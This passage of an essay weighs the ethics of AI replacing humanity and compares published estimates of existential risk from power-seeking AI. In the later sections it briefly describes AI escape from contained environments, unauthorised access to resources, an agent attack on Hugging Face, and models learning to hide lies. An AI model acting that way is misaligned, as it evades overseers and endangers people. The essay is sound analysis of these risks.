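Shiller's fourth premise applies only if living people would lose little. Without that condition, a large enough future benefit could justify almost any loss to them.

One reason to keep the condition is that a person who is killed loses her life, whereas a happy machine that nobody builds loses nothing, because it never exists. On this view, we can't cancel what we owe to living people by creating others. The most extreme form of the view implies that we owe nothing to people whose existence depends on our choices, which would excuse ruining the climate. On a more moderate form, the quality of future lives matters, but living people's claims limit what anyone may do to improve it.

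Replacing people without their consent would also be wrong whatever the results. If a builder demolishes your house while you are on holiday and puts up a better one, he has wronged you even if you come to prefer it. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, but it is less clear who could agree on humanity's behalf. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a dinner in Silicon Valley at which the host congratulated his guests, all of whom worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Those guests, like the 100 or so at Faggella's symposium, can speak only for themselves, and even a majority of the world's voters would have no right to consent to the death of the minority.

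### Being partial to people

Shiller suspects that attachment to our own species is a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. Sutton seems to agree. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with machines wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

A being's moral importance probably doesn't depend on its DNA. If a kind and intelligent Martian were drowning, we ought to pull it out whatever its cells contained. But a mother can rescue her own child first without thinking that other children matter less, and people may care about humanity in a similar way. They also care about languages, songs and places that might mean nothing to a machine. Few people would trade an old friend for a slightly wittier one, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even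 when we could replace it with something somewhat better.

The comparison with racism also fails in one respect. A racist denies existing people what he owes them, but a couple who have a baby instead of commissioning a robot take nothing from anyone who exists. But the comparison would be much closer once conscious machines existed. People could still love their own kind, but they couldn't reasonably keep every resource for themselves. Moravec regarded machines as our heirs, yet he had few qualms about holding even very superior ones in "disenfranchised bondage", on the grounds that engineers could build them to enjoy it.

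In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça go further than partiality requires by holding that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value. They consider a successor only for the case where some other threat brings humanity to the brink of extinction.

Hanson thinks we should extend that partiality to machines. Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that AIs are literally our descendants, because human evolution has long worked mostly through culture, and machines are inheriting almost as much of our culture as they can. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. One reader objected that people rarely value descendants for being descendants, and instead love particular people and humanity in general. Evolution may explain why we indulge our children, but it doesn't follow that we should indulge everything that technically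 counts as a descendant.

What the machines inherit could still matter. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that machines could make our lives more meaningful by providing a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after we die. A historian might take comfort in machines that went on reading the archives, but she would take none in machines that pulped them for raw materials.

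### Three replacements compared

These views imply different verdicts on three possible futures. In the first, people choose to have fewer children and machines gradually take over. In the second, people live in comfort but have no influence. In the third, machines suddenly kill everyone and then build a flourishing civilisation. The table assumes that the machines are conscious and happy in all three.

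| What matters | Fewer children by choice | Comfort without influence | Sudden extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | Good | Good, though people use a lot of resources | Good |
| Claims of living people | Little or no loss | Little loss, if comfort is what they want | Terrible |
| Consent | Acceptable | Wrong, unless people agreed and can change their minds | Wrong |
| Partiality to humanity | A loss | A smaller loss, because humanity continues | A loss |

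Total wellbeing is the only standard in the table by which the killing is acceptable, and by that standard it may even be better than gradual replacement. Suppose the Earth can support either eight billion people or eight billion machines whose lives are twice as good. If the replacement took a century at a steady pace, people would fill half the places on average. Total wellbeing would then be lower than if machines had taken every place at once, and the difference would be equivalent to 400 billion years of human life. Killing everyone would therefore be better by this standard unless it caused suffering as bad as losing more than 50 good years per person. This is a good reason to reject total wellbeing as a complete account of what matters, though it doesn't show that wellbeing is unimportant. If the machines felt nothing, both extinctions would be bad by the same standard, and the comfortable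 future would be best because it is the only one of the three that would still contain wellbeing.

Falling birth rates look harmless by comparison, partly because they leave people so much time to change their minds. If each generation were half the size of the one before, humanity would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to shrink from eight billion to one person. Someone partial to humanity can still regret this, just as people regret the death of a language even if every speaker was free to stop using it. It also matters why people have fewer children. Some couples would simply rather travel, but others want children and can't afford a home because machine industry has bought up the land. Their lack of children is largely a result of neglect through incentives.

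People who reject replacement disagree about a future in which people are comfortable but powerless. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* separates "true successionism", which would let machines override human interests, from "handoverism", which would put well-aligned machines in charge because they would serve those interests better. It condemns the first and finds the second plausible. It argues that a government exists to provide services such as public order, so if machines provide them better, voters might sensibly elect a machine as president. In one of its proposals, everyone has an AI representative that votes on their behalf, but they can overrule it at any time. People would keep real influence under that arrangement, so they would not be powerless.

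Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, objects to the quiet expectation that human primacy will end. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, he grants that people might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard, but he doesn't call this a positive vision. His view makes sense if people's control over their own future matters in itself, as Sparrow also believes, and not only their welfare. Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, shares the objection but says that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent machines at all.

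### Becoming the machines

Kurzweil's alternative is for people to merge with machines, through the implants and uploaded minds he described to Ghose, so that the beings that surpassed humanity would include former humans. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) likewise expected that people would one day replace their brains entirely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2017 that a merge was our best chance of surviving superintelligence, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

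The Nation argues that uploaded people would be an entirely new species because they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories at will. That may be true, but the new species could include some of the people who existed before the change. The important question for someone considering uploading is whether she would survive it.

Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a woman's brain with artificial parts each month. After 100 months none of the original brain is left, but her memories, plans and affections have continued throughout, and it would be hard to name the month in which she died. On the common view that a person survives as long as her mental life continues in this way, she is still there, and her interests count as much as before. But if artificial parts can do the work of brain cells but can't feel, she would gradually fade away, and her family might not notice, because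 she would still tell them she was fine.

Copying raises a different problem. If a company scans a woman's brain and runs the result on a computer, she may still be sitting in the waiting room. The copy remembers her childhood, but its survival would not console her much if someone were about to kill her. Moravec imagined voters allowing people to copy themselves, so that one copy could emigrate to space and another, altered to prefer staying, could remain on Earth. The two copies would then have separate interests.

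Someone could also survive a merge but lose control of her life. The Nation asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on. A company that owned them could raise her rent or switch her off. A person whose implant does most of her thinking has a similar problem if its maker can change her preferences with an update.

Merging also does little for people who refuse it or can't pay for it. Moravec worried that transformed humans might trample the planet, even by accident. In his plan, those who wanted to exceed certain human limits would have to give up their legal standing as human beings, including their vote and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to settle in space. Everyone else would stay on Earth with their pensions, and would need both the transformed humans and the machines to leave them alone.

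## How likely such a future is

Whether to let machines replace us is a more urgent question if replacement is likely. Nobody can estimate the chance from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because machines have never overtaken people. Published probabilities are therefore degrees of belief. Someone who says 10% is about as confident that replacement will happen as they would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

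People estimate the probability of such a future in several ways. Some break an argument into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Others answer surveys, where they may give the first figure that seems right. In forecasting tournaments, participants have to defend their figures and can revise them.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates the chance that machines will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers machines that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. Each estimate in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

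| By 2070 | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such machines at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Machines that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some machines seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
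| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith considered adding a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit these premises. In May 2022, a year after making the argument public, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treats all of these numbers as unstable. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering.

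Much of the dispute in earlier sections is about two of the rows: how hard it is to build machines that won't seek power, and whether people could still stop the ones that did. Someone who shares Belrose and Pope's optimism might set the estimate for the first at 10%, and someone closer to Yudkowsky might set it at 80%. The next table varies both rows and keeps Carlsmith's other four estimates.

| Safe machines are much harder to build | Damage leads to disempowerment: 10% | 40% | 80% |
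|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

The highest result is 64 times the lowest, although the two people behind them agree about everything else.

Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out cases where machines help some people dominate the rest, and failures in which no machine seeks power. The neglect that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which results from incentives, could therefore be very likely without raising his estimate.

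### Long chains and vivid stories

Yudkowsky objects that this method invites what he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps drives the answer down. Someone who never goes above 80% will get at most 26% from six steps and 7% from twelve, even if the twelve steps describe the same six events in more detail. Each estimate must also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to imagine properly. To estimate the fifth row, Carlsmith has to picture a world in which machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to prevent it. If he pictures something closer to today's world, his estimate will probably be too low. The conclusion could also be true even if some of the premises were false.

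Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, but replies that a short argument can leave necessary steps unstated. He tried a version with only three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones.

A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The first can't be more likely, because it is one case of the second. Something similar may have happened in a 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% for human extinction from AI in general and 10% for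 extinction because people failed to control AI. AI Impacts notes that different people answered the two questions and that the median was close to the boundary between answers of 5% and 10%, so the difference may be due to chance.

Carlsmith has a related doubt about his own account, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. His figure could be too low because of the long chain and too high because of the vivid story, but we can't tell from either objection how large the error would be.

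### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts has been surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. In 2023 it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5%. Others received a version with a hundred-year limit, or one about people losing control of AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median for every version was 5% or 10%.

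The group's fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found more concern. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and that about 10% of the recipients replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. The median for the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

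The question combines extinction and disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers how likely researchers think either is. A researcher who says 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

The people who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined an invitation because many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the median estimate is too high. But AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of those companies' staff are very worried, so including too few of them could make the median too low.

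A poll from around the time of Ghose's articles shows how much estimates can depend on which experts are asked. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups in 2012 and 2013 what would follow if machines became able to do most human jobs. The 170 respondents gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 18%, but the average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 8% among the most cited AI researchers. The overall average is almost the same as in December 2024, but that could be a coincidence, since the 2012–2013 question assumed that such machines would exist.

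Even people who assign such a future a substantial probability may be more concerned about other things. Portfolio also describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The answers aren't independent judgements, according to the paper, because the models have probably learned from the published polls. If they are repeating a number from those polls, their answers don't add evidence for it. The same applies to people who repeat a number they read in the polls.

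### Forecasters and other panels

Most surveys don't test how well their respondents forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to correct this by recruiting "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting a few years ahead. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 of them and 80 specialists in various risks. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams, and were rewarded for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes the 3% figure.

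The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their estimate seriously, although nobody has a record of forecasting events 80 years ahead. The specialists know more about AI, but they may have chosen the field because AI worried them.

In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel about a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr published in a Greek version, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt it knows of to forecast such things. It answers "probably not" to the question of whether AI will kill us all, but finds the odds worryingly high. Killing 10% of people would leave more than seven billion survivors, so a disaster of at least that size should be more likely than extinction.

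Other studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nothing changed. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would qualify.

Some individual estimates are far higher. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI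 and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% without giving a period, and a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but journalists are more likely to report high estimates than low ones.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% (median) |
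| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Carlsmith | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Some of these estimates differ more than they appear to because they cover different periods. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's figure implies a risk of at least 1% a year, more than 25 times the yearly risk implied by the figure from the tournament's AI specialists.

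A reader of Hanania's article points out that some low forecasts may already assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those forecasts as proof that restrictions are unnecessary.

### Ghose's dates and today's

Kurzweil's forecast that computers would be as smart as people by 2029 was bold but not absurd when Ghose reported it in 2013. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2022, and a 50% chance by 2040.

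| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, to Ghose | Computers as smart as people | 2029 |
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |

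The survey dates are medians for a 50% chance. The last two rows come from the same survey but differ by 56 years, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of a job as more than its tasks, or perhaps they hadn't thought much about either question. A date from such a survey can easily be decades out just because of how the question was worded.

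Other methods tend to give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, put AGI in the 2030s. Some forecasters expect very rapid change before Kurzweil's first date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". However, Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which makes forecasts about AI, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

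Kurzweil's second date, 2045, was for machines far more intelligent than people. Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it 75% likely that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of matching them, but only 10% likely within two years. If machines matched people in 2040, 2070 would therefore be a more natural date than 2045. Hibbard's forecast, some time this century, still fits nearly everyone's dates, though a range of almost a century carries little risk of being wrong.

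### Why informed people disagree

People who disagree about these numbers mostly agree that human extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted each premise by type, such as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. On existential risk, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their claims about causes. Values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about whether AI companions are good for people.

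Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what present systems can do. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences as they go. For example, he expects your own AI assistant to block a machine that tries to manipulate you, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require extremely complex software to run without a fault for a century or more, and that people might not get a second chance after a failure.

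Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up, since a 0.5% chance of disaster each year comes to about 39% over a century. But the lack of a guarantee against disaster doesn't show that the yearly risk is as high as 0.5%. Engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either. LeCun's example of spam filters gives little reassurance about a disaster that leaves no survivors, because the filters improved when people could survive their mistakes and learn from them.

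Koçak and colleagues don't judge who is right, and their software had to infer unstated premises in about three-quarters of the arguments. If their diagnosis is correct, though, evidence could eventually settle much of the dispute. They note that an earlier project brought opposing experts together for months but produced little agreement, so experts may be slow to persuade one another.

### The case for slow change

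In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail against expecting sudden upheaval. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products well. The last stage is usually slow. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. Productivity didn't rise much until the buildings and the work had been redesigned around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes could kill somebody.

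They also expect people to stay in control. They think a machine's power to change the world matters more than its intelligence, and that people can limit this power without being cleverer than the machine. A bank can restrict which accounts its software may access, record everything it does and require a person to approve large payments. More and more human work might consist of this kind of supervision. Like *SciFi-Benchmark*, they doubt that a machine that badly misunderstood its instructions would ever become powerful.

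If people adopt these machines slowly, several of Carlsmith's estimates should be lower, especially the chance that a costly failure ends in permanent disempowerment. People would have time to notice mistakes, and the machines would have less to seize.

The best reply is that AI companies can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish training it, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many of the researchers interviewed expected the leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. If they do, a hospital's caution would not slow those models' improvement, and outsiders might have little chance to test them. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that a company can be harmed by agents it never chose to use. Competition could weaken supervision too, as Kulveit and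 colleagues argue.

Forecasters aren't sure that this faster route exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters.

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is strong for software and AI research, where companies can change quickly without anyone's permission. Their argument is more convincing for mines, hospitals and power grids. A sudden loss of control over computer networks is therefore more plausible than the sudden replacement of all human workers.

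### Faster progress and the chance of harm

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

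Forecasters who underestimated machines' chances of winning a mathematics medal may still be right about whether machines would harm people. In Carlsmith's table, for example, if we became certain that people could build the machines he describes, the first row would rise from 65% to 100%, but his result would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Any further increase would have to come from the other rows.

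Faster progress could affect those rows in either direction. It leaves researchers less time to learn how to build safe machines, but it may also have produced visible failures while machines are still weak enough for people to stop. Carlsmith calls such failures "warning shots", and his examples include breaking out of contained environments and gaining unauthorised access to resources. The attack on Hugging Face was a fairly clear warning shot by that standard.

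But he doubts that warnings are enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments still haven't solved climate change. Penalising a machine for lying may teach it to tell only lies nobody will catch. More capable machines will also be better at predicting what people can detect, so fewer warnings could mean either that machines have become safer or better at hiding.

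### What the public expects

Many members of the public are worried too. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News. Of those surveyed, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. We can't compare the 53% with the researchers' median of 10%, because the 53% is the share of people who chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely". Someone who thinks the chance is 10% might well call that "somewhat likely".

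The American public is also less hopeful about AI than experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of a random sample of adults in Sweden, which received 1,026 replies, a response rate of about 25%. Mass unemployment was the most widely expected of the harms, at 41%. About 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected computers or robots that could do every kind of job as well as people. Some respondents evidently think that machines could escape human control before they can match people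 at every job.
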